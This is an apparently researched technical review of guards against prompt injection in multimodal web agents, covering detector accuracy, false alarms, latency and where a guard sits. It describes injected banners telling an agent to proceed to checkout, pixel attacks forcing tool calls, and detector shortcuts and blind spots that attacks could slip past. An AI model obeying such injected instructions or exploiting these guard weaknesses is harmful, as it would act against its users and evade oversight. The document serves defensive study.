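With full calibration, Phi-3.5 reached an F1 of 0.87 on text and images combined. It caught 80% of the attacks and flagged 4.9% of the harmless inputs. GPT-4.1 Mini, given only a prompt, scored higher overall (0.93) but lower on images (0.85).

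On Phi-3.5's images, full calibration produced more false alarms than resetting the threshold alone. It set the threshold at only 0.06 and used eight layers with 11 neighbours each, so five or six malicious neighbours out of 88 were enough to raise an alarm. This kept false alarms within the 0.1% limit on the validation images, but all 1,000 harmless ones came from one collection. In the final test, SALLIE flagged 10.7% of the harmless images, including 37% of those from one small set. A developer following the validation results would have chosen this version over the one that later scored 0.99.

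Other activation-based detectors had the same problem. PIShield flagged all 600 harmless texts in the final test when Azov and colleagues set its threshold by the same rule. A developer therefore needs harmless examples from the sites and documents the agent will handle, and enough of them to measure a low false positive rate.

A detector's overall score can also hide its complete failure on one kind of attack. When fully calibrated on Gemma 3, SALLIE caught 99% of the VPI-Bench attacks but none of the 140 injections from another benchmark, Astra. It caught 76% of the Astra attacks when Azov and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens instead of using only the last token's vector. The other tokens' vectors evidently contained useful information that was missing from the one SALLIE normally uses. But averaging was unusable for text, where it flagged more than 80% of the harmless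 inputs.

### Where RCS-KCD does better

The closest earlier method is RCS-KCD, which Hua and colleagues designed to detect jailbreaks of VLMs. It also compares activations with stored examples, but first trains a small network to move harmless and malicious examples apart. It then uses a single layer and computes

s(x) = d₄₀(x, harmless) − d₄₀(x, malicious),

where d₄₀ is the distance to the 40th-nearest example of that kind. A high score means that malicious examples are closer.

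Azov and colleagues ran RCS-KCD on the same models and data as SALLIE, with the same rule for choosing the threshold. They trained it three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. SALLIE's results here are for full calibration.

| Model | Detector | F1, all inputs | F1, images | FPR, text | FPR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | SALLIE | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 10.7% |
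| Phi-3.5 | RCS-KCD | 0.91 | 0.97 | 32% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 | SALLIE | 0.84 | 0.83 | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | RCS-KCD | 0.81 | 0.83 | 4% | 34% |
| SmolVLM2 | SALLIE | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | RCS-KCD | 0.18 | 0.25 | 7% | 1% |

On Phi-3.5, RCS-KCD has a higher F1 than SALLIE because it catches nearly all the text injections, while SALLIE misses 32% of them. But RCS-KCD also flags about a third of the harmless texts. These false alarms lower its F1 only slightly because the test has more attacks than harmless inputs, and even a detector that flagged everything would score 0.75. The average of recall and the share of harmless inputs allowed is almost the same for both, 0.871 for RCS-KCD and 0.875 for SALLIE.

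The averages for Gemma 3 are also somewhat misleading. RCS-KCD scored 0.88, 0.89 and 0.65 in its three training runs, so it beat SALLIE's 0.84 in two of them. SALLIE gives the same result each time because it has no random training step. This consistency makes it easier to deploy but not necessarily more accurate.

### Is SALLIE detecting instructions or a type of image?

Of the 646 attack images, 340 are typeset text on a plain background and 306 are VPI-Bench screenshots. The typeset images include 200 jailbreaks, which aren't injections. The 460 harmless images all come from visual question answering datasets, which contain photographs, charts and other pictures. A detector that flagged every web page and image of typeset text could get a very high score without distinguishing attacks from harmless text.

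The stored examples include harmless web screenshots, which should make this shortcut less useful. But they come from WAInjectBench, for which Liu and colleagues collected 1,724 attacked screenshots and only 722 harmless ones. If a model's last-token vector reflected only that an image was a web screenshot, its nearest neighbours would be a random selection of these screenshots, about 70% of them malicious. The average score would then be about 0.70, just above the 0.68 threshold that gave Phi-3.5 its best result. This doesn't show that SALLIE works that way, but the published test can't rule it out.

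The attacked screenshots also include 145 from VPI-Bench, which Azov and colleagues treat as unseen in the final test. The VPI-Bench results are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than they seem.

A better test would include harmless commands in the same typeset format, and VPI-Bench pages with ordinary messages in place of the attacks, much like the matched twins in Mind2Web-Injection. If SALLIE flagged few of these, it would have to be responding to something about what the words ask for. If it flagged them as often as the attacks, its score of 0.99 would mostly reflect the type of image.

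In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran this kind of test on a different detector. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations, to recognise screenshots with an attack banner. They then replaced the banner's contents while keeping its position, font and colour. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance.

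| Banner | AUC, this banner against clean screens | AUC, attack banner against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe almost perfectly separated both attacked screens and screens with gibberish banners from clean ones, but it couldn't distinguish the attacks from the gibberish. However, the gibberish kept some of the attacks' typography, such as punctuation and capital letters. The probe was somewhat better at distinguishing attacks from harmless commands, scoring the attack higher in 18 of 20 pairs, so the meaning of the words may have had some effect, though there were only five different harmless commands.

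They found another shortcut in attacks added to the page text. A classifier that used four simple numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, separated attacked from clean inputs perfectly. The activation probe's AUC on those attacks was only 0.705. These results come from one model and 80 recorded tasks, with 20 used for testing, so SALLIE might do better on the same test.

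### Do activation detectors work on new attacks?

The evidence from text is mixed. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new data. By contrast, in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that probes reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes had not seen the test's attacks, agent instructions or types of task before.

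The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on only a few examples, it did much better on familiar data than on new data, and the gap narrowed as they added more examples. But their harmless examples are steps where the latest tool output contains no injection. They don't include matched harmless commands, so even these probes might partly rely on wording or format.

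The models still followed many injections that could be distinguished from harmless text using the models' activations. Dong and colleagues therefore used a probe to determine when to insert short reasoning about injection risk at the start of the model's answer. On difficult test cases, this reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B.

### JailGuard compares answers to altered copies

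A guard can also look for signs of an attack in the model's answers. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that attacks are more fragile than ordinary inputs. Small changes to the image may break an attack and change the answer, while the answer to a harmless image should stay much the same.

JailGuard makes several altered copies of the input, eight by default, with changes such as rotation or blur. It sends each copy to the model and measures how similar the answers are. For answer i, it scales the similarities to all the answers so that they add up to 1, which gives a distribution Qᵢ. It then compares every pair of distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

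D(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) = Σₘ Qᵢ(m) log[Qᵢ(m) / Qⱼ(m)].

D is zero when the distributions are identical. If seven answers describe a shop page and the eighth follows an injected instruction, the eighth has a different pattern of similarities and D rises. JailGuard raises an alarm if the largest value of D exceeds a threshold, which is 0.025 for images.

JailGuard's developers reported 82.9% accuracy on their own image test, which covers both jailbreaks and injections. JailGuard did much worse on injected web images, where Du and colleagues measured an average recall of 0.08 and false positive rate of 0.28. The false positive rate averaged 0.54 for single pictures and 0.02 for screenshots. Because the test has more screenshots than single pictures, JailGuard flagged about 14% of the harmless images overall. On VWA-Adv's altered photos, its recall was 0.45, lower than its false positive rate on harmless pictures,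 so an alarm on those photos was no evidence of an attack.

Liu and colleagues tested JailGuard on nearly the same images and got an average recall of 0.07 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05. In their test, MiniGPT-4 described each altered copy of an image. This may be a poor way to reveal an injection meant for an agent, since a model can describe a pop-up consistently without following its instructions. Large, readable text also tends to survive the alterations. If the model follows the instruction in every copy, its answers agree and JailGuard does not flag the image.

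The choice of model seems to matter. When Azov and colleagues ran JailGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it caught 56% of the injections in images and flagged 13% of the harmless images. Their version also flagged any input whose answers all contained refusal phrases, which may account for some of the improvement. JailGuard had to generate eight answers for every input.

### AVERT tests whether an answer depends on unusual activations

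*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's activations instead of the image. It focuses on pixel attacks that force a particular output, such as an advert or a tool call.

The model first answers the user's question normally. AVERT compares the activations with statistics from clean images and identifies a few directions in which they differ most. It then calculates how likely the same answer would be with those directions removed. The score for this test is

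s = (1/3) Σₜ [log p(yₜ) − log p⊥(yₜ)],

where p and p⊥ are the probabilities of answer token yₜ before and after the removal, and the sum covers the three tokens with the largest drops. If the probability of each of those tokens fell from 90% to 0.9%, s would be about 4.6, a sign that the answer depended heavily on the unusual activations.

AVERT also replaces the user's question with an unrelated one, such as "What is 17 plus 25?", and checks whether the original answer is still likely. A forced advert may stay likely, while a real answer about the picture should not. If either test raises an alarm, AVERT has the model answer the original question again without the unusual directions. A false alarm therefore doesn't block the user's task, though the second answer may be less accurate.

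Nguyen and colleagues used AVERT to reduce the average attack success rate on four open VLMs from between 86% and 90% to at most 0.6%. The models kept at least 96% of their normal performance across 13 benchmarks. On the development data, AVERT flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers. The tests didn't include WebInject or VWA-Adv, and the attacks they used aren't representative of ordinary-looking notices with readable text, which might not produce unusual activations.

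### Access to the model

SALLIE and RCS-KCD read a model's activations, so a developer needs a model with open weights and the means to run it. Both methods also need labeled examples of harmless and malicious inputs. AVERT reads and changes activations inside the protected model. JailGuard only sends inputs and receives answers, so it can protect a model available only as an online service.

Azov and colleagues suggest putting a small open model in front of a closed one and running SALLIE on the small model, but they haven't tested this. Dong and colleagues provide some supporting evidence from text. Their probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections in other agents' records about as well as probes on those agents' own activations did.

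Detecting injections from a separate model's activations may not work against pixel attacks such as WebInject, which the attacker tunes to the agent's own model. An image that changes the behaviour of the agent's model could leave the separate model's activations looking normal.

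## Where the guard sits and how much delay it adds

A guard can inspect content before the protected model reads it, while the model is choosing an action, or after the model has proposed one. Its position determines what it can still prevent and how much of its running time adds to the user's wait.

### Before, during or after the model's choice

Suppose again that the user has asked only for the price of a pair of glasses, and the page has a banner with an instruction for the agent to continue to checkout.

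A guard placed before the model screens the page, so the agent reads the banner only if the guard allows the page. SnapGuard works this way. A guard in this position can also remove content and let the task continue. *RAISED* (2026) describes a text filter that runs Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on every new tool response and replaces any flagged response with a notice that the data was omitted. The agent never sees the injected words, but it also loses the rest of the response, perhaps including the price.

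A guard that runs in parallel receives the page at the same time as the agent. It can't stop the agent from reading a banner on the page, but it can block a click on the banner, because the agent has to wait for the guard's verdict before clicking.

A guard placed after the model also sees the proposed action. If the agent ignores the banner and reports the price, the guard can let it finish, whereas a guard that judges only the page might stop a task that was going well. A developer could also give this guard the address behind a button the agent wants to click, which would help with ordinary-looking notices that lead to a hostile site. But the guard can't decide until the agent has chosen an action. For this reason, *WARD*, by Cao and colleagues, criticises defences that depend on the agent's predicted actions or reasoning.

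A system can also limit what the agent may do at important steps, whether or not a guard has detected an attack. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) lists this alongside checks on a model's inputs and outputs, and warns that chaining several checks slows an application down.

### The action gateway

In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen and colleagues set out the parallel design as a loop. At step t the browser is in some state eₜ. The system sends the same screenshot, page text and user's request to the agent and the guard. The agent updates its memory and proposes an action aₜ, which waits at a gateway. The guard returns gₜ, which is 1 to allow the action and 0 to block it. If the guard blocks the action, the system asks the user, and hₜ is 1 if the user approves. The next state is

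eₜ₊₁ = T(eₜ, aₜ) if gₜ = 1, or if gₜ = 0 and hₜ = 1;
eₜ₊₁ = END otherwise,

where T(eₜ, aₜ) is the state of the browser after the action. END stops the whole task, not just the current step.

If the agent proposes clicking on the checkout banner and the guard blocks it, the user can still approve the click, perhaps because they now want to buy the glasses. If the user refuses, the task ends without a price. The rule doesn't let the agent try again without the suspicious text.

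The rule doesn't remove that text from the agent's memory either. Suppose the guard flags a page, but the proposed action looks harmless and the user approves it. The injected instruction could still influence the agent several pages later, when the guard is inspecting a clean page. A guard placed before the model avoids this problem for the attacks it catches.

Some injections change what the agent tells the user without requiring a click. To stop these, the gateway would have to hold back the agent's final answer as well as its actions in the browser.

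### Calculating the delay

Let A be the time the agent takes to choose an action and G the time the guard takes to reach a verdict. If one runs after the other, the step takes A + G, so the guard adds its full running time G. This is true whether the guard comes before or after the agent. If they run in parallel, the step takes as long as the slower of the two, so the guard adds

max(A, G) − A = max(0, G − A).

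Cao and colleagues measured how long the agent and the guard each took per step on WebArena's ordinary web tasks. The agents used models available as online services, and the guards ran on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), checking one page at a time. An agent based on GPT-4o took 4.84 seconds per step and WebAgentGuard-8B took 10.03 seconds, so running them in parallel adds 5.19 seconds per step. The agent needed 7,605 steps for 802 tasks, or about 9.5 steps per task, so the delay totals about 49 seconds per task. Running the same guard in series would add about 95 seconds per task.

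WARD-2B took 2.37 seconds. When it runs in parallel with the agent, it finishes first and adds no delay. Running it in series would add about 22 seconds per task.

The next table applies the formula to all the guards and agents in this test. Times are in seconds per step.

| Guard | Added in series | Added beside Claude 3.7 Sonnet (11.99 s) | Added beside GPT-4o (4.84 s) | Added beside Gemini 3 Flash (3.64 s) |
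|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-0.8B | 2.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WARD-2B | 2.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 8.81 | 0 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 10.03 | 0 | 5.19 | 6.39 |

The added delay depends as much on the agent's speed as on the guard's. WebAgentGuard-8B adds no delay when it runs alongside the slowest agent, but it adds more than six seconds alongside the fastest. WARD-2B finishes only 1.27 seconds before Gemini 3 Flash does, so it could add a noticeable delay to a faster agent.

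The zeros also slightly understate the delay, because they are calculated from average times. Suppose an agent always takes 3 seconds, and a guard takes 1 second on half the pages and 5 seconds on the other half. Both average 3 seconds, so the formula gives no delay. But the guard adds 2 seconds on each of the slower pages, or 1 second per step on average. Applying the formula to each step and then averaging the results avoids this error.

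### Two very different times for WebAgentGuard

Chen and colleagues reported much shorter times for their own guard, 2.15 seconds for the 4B version and 3.24 seconds for the 8B version. On that evidence, neither version would delay any of the three agents in the table.

Neither the hardware nor the agents' times explain the difference. Both teams used a single H200, and both papers give identical figures for three agents on another framework, which suggests that they share those measurements.

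Output length is a more promising explanation because the guard generates its reasoning one token at a time. The *WARD* paper gives token counts, which we can use to calculate the generation speed.

| Guard, on WebArena | Tokens written | Seconds | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-0.8B | 131 | 2.24 | 59 |
| WARD-2B | 128 | 2.37 | 54 |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 400 | 8.81 | 45 |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 418 | 10.03 | 42 |

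Chen and colleagues don't report token counts. At the speeds in the table, the 4B version could write only about 100 tokens in the time they report, and the 8B version about 135. The same models are unlikely to have written so much less, although the two teams used different pages and sampling settings.

The software is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues used vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, while Cao and colleagues don't name the program they used. If the guards wrote about 400 tokens in both tests, Chen and colleagues' times imply speeds of about 186 and 129 tokens per second, which are plausible for vLLM on an H200. The table also shows that WebAgentGuard-8B takes only about 40% longer per token than WARD-0.8B, despite having ten times as many parameters, which suggests that much of the time went on fixed overheads in the software.

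Chen and colleagues don't give a batch size, and vLLM can process many pages at once. If they divided the total time by the number of pages, the result would be shorter than the time an agent waits for a single verdict.

The 49-second delay is therefore a measurement of one setup, and better software might remove it. WARD would probably run faster on that software too, and it would still write only about a third as many tokens.

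### Running times by design

The published times for other guards range from about a tenth of a second to more than a minute.

| Guard | Seconds per image or page | What the guard does | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect, label only | 0.11 (median) | Reads an image and writes a label | Avinash and colleagues |
| HiddenDetect | 0.42 | Measures how far activations are from those of harmless inputs | Azov and colleagues |
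| SALLIE | 0.54 to 2.0 | Compares activations with stored examples | Azov and colleagues |
| SnapGuard | 1.81 | Runs OCR twice | Du and colleagues |
| WARD | 2.2 to 2.5 | Writes 128 to 152 tokens | Cao and colleagues |
| WebAgentGuard | 2.2 to 3.2 | Writes reasoning and a verdict | Chen and colleagues, *WebAgentGuard* |
| WebAgentGuard | 8.8 to 10.0 | Writes 400 to 469 tokens | Cao and colleagues |
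| JailGuard | 6.1 | Compares answers to altered copies | Du and colleagues |
| JailGuard | 12.9 (median) | Generates eight answers | Azov and colleagues |
| GPT-4o as judge | 14.5 | Calls an online service | Du and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-OCR and a text detector | 79 to 80 | Extracts the text, then classifies it | Du and colleagues |

These times come from different hardware, so a difference of a second or two may mean little. Online services are especially hard to compare. GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds as a judge in Du and colleagues' test but 4.84 seconds to choose an action in Cao and colleagues'. Du and colleagues cite research in which delays of more than 4 seconds made agents significantly worse to use. GPT-4o's delay as a judge exceeds this before the agent acts.

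SnapGuard runs entirely on an ordinary processor. OCR takes 1.788 of its 1.810 seconds, or 98.8%, and the texture score takes 0.021 seconds. Using GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL to extract the text raises the total to about 16 seconds and barely improves accuracy. Reported times for the text detectors understate the delay if they exclude OCR. PromptGuard classifies a page's text in 0.01 seconds, but DeepSeek-OCR first needs 78.69 seconds to extract it.

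On images, SALLIE spends more time searching its stored examples than running the model. With Gemma 3, the model takes 0.17 seconds and the search takes 1.02 seconds. Azov and colleagues report that shortening the vectors from 2,560 numbers to 64 brings the search below 0.05 seconds, with nearly the same detection results on their validation data. Their image times leave out running the image encoder and moving data between processors, so the real delay would be longer.

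SALLIE's slowest time, 2.0 seconds on Phi-3.5, was measured using full vectors of 3,072 numbers. The version that scored an F1 of 0.99 on images uses vectors of only 512 numbers. A search with 512 numbers took 0.42 seconds on text, so this more accurate version would probably take about 0.7 seconds, not counting image encoding.

### Reading the page and writing the verdict

A language model reads its input in one pass and can process many tokens at the same time. It then writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A guard's running time is therefore roughly

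G ≈ R + n × w,

where R is the time to read the input, n is the number of tokens written and w is the time per written token.

Protect, a guard from the company FutureAGI, writes a label first and then an explanation. For images, the median time is 107 milliseconds to the label and 738 to the end of the explanation, so the explanation takes about 85% of the total. For text, the figures are 65 and 653 milliseconds. The system acts on the label immediately and saves the explanation for later review, so the user waits only for the label. The slowest 1% of image labels took 126 milliseconds or more, which makes the delay fairly predictable.

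However, Avinash and colleagues had no images containing prompt injections, so the 107-millisecond figure comes from other kinds of image check. It measures how quickly a small model can label a picture, not whether the model can recognise an injected instruction.

Writing the label first also means that the written reasoning can't affect the verdict. WARD and WebAgentGuard reason first, so they can't use this shortcut without retraining, and it's not clear how much accuracy they would lose. On Protect's text injections, the version trained to write only a label had an F1 of 96.6%, compared with 94.1% for the version that reasoned first. But reasoning may help more when a guard has to judge whether a command on a crowded page fits the user's request.

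A guard can also give a verdict without generating any text. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, trained a linear classifier on the activations at one layer of each of four text guards. The guard processes the input up to that layer and stops. This was more than three times faster on average than waiting for the guard's own verdict, partly because it also skips the later layers. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless inputs allowed, rose by 16.4 percentage points on kinds of data that the classifier hadn't seen in training. The gain may come more from the training than from the activations, because guards such as Llama Guard were trained to find harmful content, while Narendra's classifier was trained on injections. The test used inputs of 1,024 tokens and no images, so the speed-up might be different for a guard that reads a large screenshot.

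### Large screens and tall pages

The time to read an image depends on its size. An image encoder that divides the image into square patches 14 pixels wide produces about 4,700 vectors for a 1,280 × 720 screenshot. A screenshot of a whole page can be ten times as tall, which gives about 47,000 vectors. Some models merge neighbouring patches to reduce these numbers, but the number of vectors still grows in proportion to the image's area. The model also compares each vector with the others, and this work grows with the square of the number of vectors.

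Shrinking the screenshot makes the guard faster but can make small text unreadable. If the agent still receives the full-size image, it may read an instruction that the guard can't. WARD keeps screenshots at their original resolution.

A developer could divide tall pages instead, giving the guard a small version of the whole page and a set of overlapping tiles at higher resolution. The small version would preserve the layout and the tiles would keep the text readable. The overlap would make it less likely that a cut runs through an instruction. The page's score could then be the highest score of any view:

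f(page) = max(f(small version), f(tile 1), …, f(tile k)).

Processing an image as ten separate tiles takes about a tenth as many comparisons between vectors as processing it whole. Using the highest tile score for the page also prevents a small injection from being averaged out.

Each extra tile adds another chance of a false alarm. If every view of a harmless page had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, a page checked as ten tiles plus a small version of the whole page would be flagged about 10.5% of the time. A developer therefore needs to set the threshold using whole pages, including tall ones.

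### Using a cheap check first

Most pages contain no attack, so a system can run a fast check on every page and call a slower guard only when the result is uncertain. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a text-only version called GuardChain. It first checks each prompt against a list of patterns, which takes less than a millisecond. A small classifier on a CPU then allows or blocks the prompt, or passes it to a larger model on a GPU if the classifier's confidence is within 0.15 of the boundary between allowing and blocking.

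If the fast check takes C seconds, the slow one takes E seconds and a share q of pages needs both, the average running time is C + qE. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fast check takes 0.2 seconds and sends 20% of pages to the slow one. With WARD-2B as the slow check, the average falls from 2.37 to about 0.67 seconds. Adding the fast check would save the user 1.7 seconds per step if the guard runs in series with the agent. It would save no time if the guard runs in parallel with the GPT-4o agent, because WARD-2B already finishes before the agent does, but it would still cut GPU use by 80%.

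A quick first check also reduces the delay from a slower guard in both arrangements. WebAgentGuard-8B takes 10.03 seconds, so a page that needs both checks takes 10.23 seconds, which is 5.39 seconds longer than the agent takes. Because only one page in five needs both, the average delay when the guard runs in parallel with the agent falls from 5.19 to about 1.1 seconds per step.

The lightweight first check can score an attack as clearly safe, so the attack never reaches the better guard. If this happens with 10% of attacks, the whole system can't catch more than 90%, however good the second stage is. In GuardChain's tests, narrowing the range of scores treated as uncertain reduced the number of calls to the GPU model but increased the share of missed attacks.

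One of the simple classifiers and a GPU model shared only 23% of their errors, which favours combining models. But running them in stages helps only if the first stage has low confidence on the prompts it gets wrong. With screenshots, a lightweight check of the page text could rate a page harmless with high confidence when the attack is in an image that the check doesn't process. The first stage would need to check the images too, or send every page with images it can't check to the next stage.

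### The computing cost of running in parallel

Running a guard in parallel reduces the user's wait but not the computation. WARD-2B still uses about 22 seconds of GPU time per WebArena task, or about 6 hours for 1,000 tasks. WebAgentGuard-8B would use about 26 hours on the same setup. Processing several users' pages together could lower both figures, although each user might wait slightly longer for a verdict.

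The parallel design also wastes the agent's work on pages that the guard blocks. A guard placed before the agent can stop the step before the agent runs, but this saves little when few pages contain attacks. A guard can also need extra memory. SALLIE's stored examples take up between 3.3 and 10.7 gigabytes, depending on the model.

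## False alarms and what they cost in ordinary use

A guard that adds no delay can still hold up the user by flagging harmless pages. Each false alarm either ends a task that was going well or requires the user to make a decision.

### Why ordinary pages trip guards

Web pages are full of commands, such as "add to cart" in shops and "accept" or "choose settings" in cookie notices, and support pages consist mostly of steps to follow. A guard that has learned to associate commands with attacks will flag all of these. Cao and colleagues name tutorials and support pages as typical triggers for earlier guards.

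Telling a guard to expect commands in a page's own interface, as Lee and Choi did in their prompt, helps some models more than others. Multiplying each model's false positive rate by the share of its false alarms that came from the page's interface, rather than from the added text, roughly estimates how often it would flag an untouched page. The estimates are 0.3% of harmless pages for Qwen3-VL-32B, 2.1% for GPT-5.6-luna and 37% for Gemma-3-27B.

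Pages about prompt injection are a harder case because they quote real attacks. When Google searched a public web archive for injections in 2026, false positives overwhelmed the early results, many of them from research papers, educational posts and security articles. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar search of part of the October 2025 archive, in which the researchers validated matches extensively before counting any as injections. A guard has a few seconds to distinguish a quoted attack from a live one.

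### From screens to tasks

Guards usually check every step, so a task with many steps has many chances of a false alarm. If f is the FPR per step, n is the number of steps and alarms are independent, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Cao and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate per step on WebArena, treating all its pages as harmless. WebAgentGuard-8B flagged 13.12% of the GPT-4o agent's 7,605 steps, and WARD-2B flagged 0.25%. If false alarms are independent across steps and a task takes about 9.5 steps, WebAgentGuard-8B would interrupt about 74% of tasks and WARD-2B about 2.3%.

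They also measured how many fewer tasks each agent completed with a guard attached. Each cell in the table lists the percentage of steps flagged, then the drop in task completion in percentage points.

| Guard | GPT-4o agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent | Gemini 3 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 7.17 / 5.91 | 5.27 / 6.51 | 5.05 / 9.00 |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 13.12 / 7.88 | 11.55 / 9.76 | 13.62 / 11.47 |
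| WARD-0.8B | 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| WARD-2B | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.37 |

WARD's losses are two or three tasks per agent, too few to tell which version is better. The gap between WARD and WebAgentGuard is much too large to be due to chance.

On WebArena, the false alarm rates of WebAgentGuard-8B and WARD-2B differ by a factor of about 50. This gap would have been hard to predict from WARD-Test, where each flagged 19 of the 1,500 harmless pages, or 1.3%. Cao and colleagues don't explain the gap, but one possible reason is that a page that triggers a false alarm counts once in a test set, while an agent may spend many steps on that page.

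Alarm rates also vary between sites. With the GPT-4o agent, WebAgentGuard-8B flagged 19.6% of steps on WebArena's Reddit site and 18.5% on GitLab, a platform for software projects, but only 6.2% on the map site and 4.6% on Wikipedia. With the Gemini agent, the rate on Reddit was 28.3%. Reddit and GitLab contain a lot of text that users wrote for one another, including advice and setup instructions.

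### Why the agents lost fewer tasks than the formula suggests

WebAgentGuard-8B cost the GPT-4o agent 7.88 points, far less than the 74% of tasks that independent alarms would have interrupted.

This is partly because alarms cluster. An agent may take several steps on one page, scrolling or filling in a form, and a guard that flags the page once will probably flag it again. WebAgentGuard-8B raised about 998 alarms in these runs. If the alarms had been spread independently, they would have affected about 590 tasks. If they had come in runs of five within the same task, they could have affected no more than 200. Alarms also cluster by site.

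Tasks also vary in length, which lowers the estimate even if alarms are independent. Suppose half the tasks take 2 steps and half take 17, so the average is still 9.5. At an FPR of 13.12%, the guard would interrupt 25% of the short tasks and 91% of the long ones, or 58% of all tasks instead of 74%.

Finally, some of the interrupted tasks would have failed anyway. If an agent completes 20% of its tasks without a guard, a guard that stops every task lowers its completion rate by only 20 percentage points. A guard that stopped 74% of tasks at random would lower it by about 15 points.

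This last effect makes the measured loss look smaller than it is. The published percentages are consistent with a count over all tasks, including those the agent would have failed anyway. Cao and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agents completed without a guard. If the GPT-4o agent completed 20%, a loss of 7.88 points means the guard stopped it from completing about two in five of the tasks that would have worked, compared with about one in eight if it completed 60%.

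False alarms may reduce task completion more for better agents. WebAgentGuard-4B flagged fewer steps with the Gemini agent than with the GPT-4o agent (5.05% against 7.17%) but lowered its task completion rate more (9.00 points against 5.91). One explanation is that the Gemini agent would have completed more of the tasks that the guard interrupted. If so, the same guard would lower a current agent's completion rate more than it lowered the rates of these older agents.

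### How often an alarm is right

The precision of a guard depends on its recall r, its FPR f and the share of screens π that contain an attack:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On a test set that is half attacks (π = 0.5), a guard with perfect recall and an FPR of 0.25% has a precision of 99.75%. The next table keeps the assumption of perfect recall but uses an invented attack rate of one screen in 10,000. The table's two false positive rates are the ones measured on WebArena with the GPT-4o agent.

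| In 1,000,000 screens | FPR of 0.25% (WARD-2B) | FPR of 13.12% (WebAgentGuard-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 2,500 | about 131,200 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| False alarms per attack caught | 25 | 1,312 |

So a guard that is right in 399 of 400 alarms on a balanced test would be right in about one of 26 in ordinary use. Better recall can't help, because recall is already perfect here. For half its alarms to be correct, the guard would need an FPR of about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 harmless screens. The WebArena test is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms in 7,605 independent steps, the true rate could be as high as 0.04%, and steps on the same page are not independent.

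A guard with low precision can still be useful. If a user needs half a minute to check an alarm, checking 25 false alarms for each attack caught takes about 13 minutes, which is reasonable if it stops a theft from a bank account. Checking 1,312 false alarms for each attack caught would take about 11 hours.

How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on where the guard is used. If one message in 100 in a targeted company's inbox contained an attack, 80% of the alarms from the guard with an FPR of 0.25% would be correct. On an encyclopedia, where attacks are rarer, almost all of the same guard's alarms might be false.

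### Asking the user

Chen and colleagues tested how much it helps to let the user overrule WebAgentGuard-8B on WebArena's shopping and map sites. They simulated a user who confirms that a harmless page is safe the first time the guard flags it, after which the agent continues. Without confirmation, the agent completed a smaller share of tasks with the guard than without it, especially on the shopping site, where tasks are longer and later steps depend on earlier ones. Confirmation recovered part of the loss, and the researchers concluded that the guard did not substantially reduce performance when users could confirm pages.

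The shopping and map sites are relatively easy for this guard. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, its alarm rate and task loss on both sites were lower than overall for all three agents. Every page was also harmless, so the simulated user was always right to approve. The experiment measures how much work confirmation saves, but not how many attacks a user would approve.

A real user's approval is less reliable. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying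 close attention to what they approve.

The developer blog Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its catch rate did not fall over time.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation. The starting figure may matter more, because it means people missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had seen many requests. Asking less often would therefore solve only part of the problem. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they do use judgement when the question is about the whole task and they can understand it.

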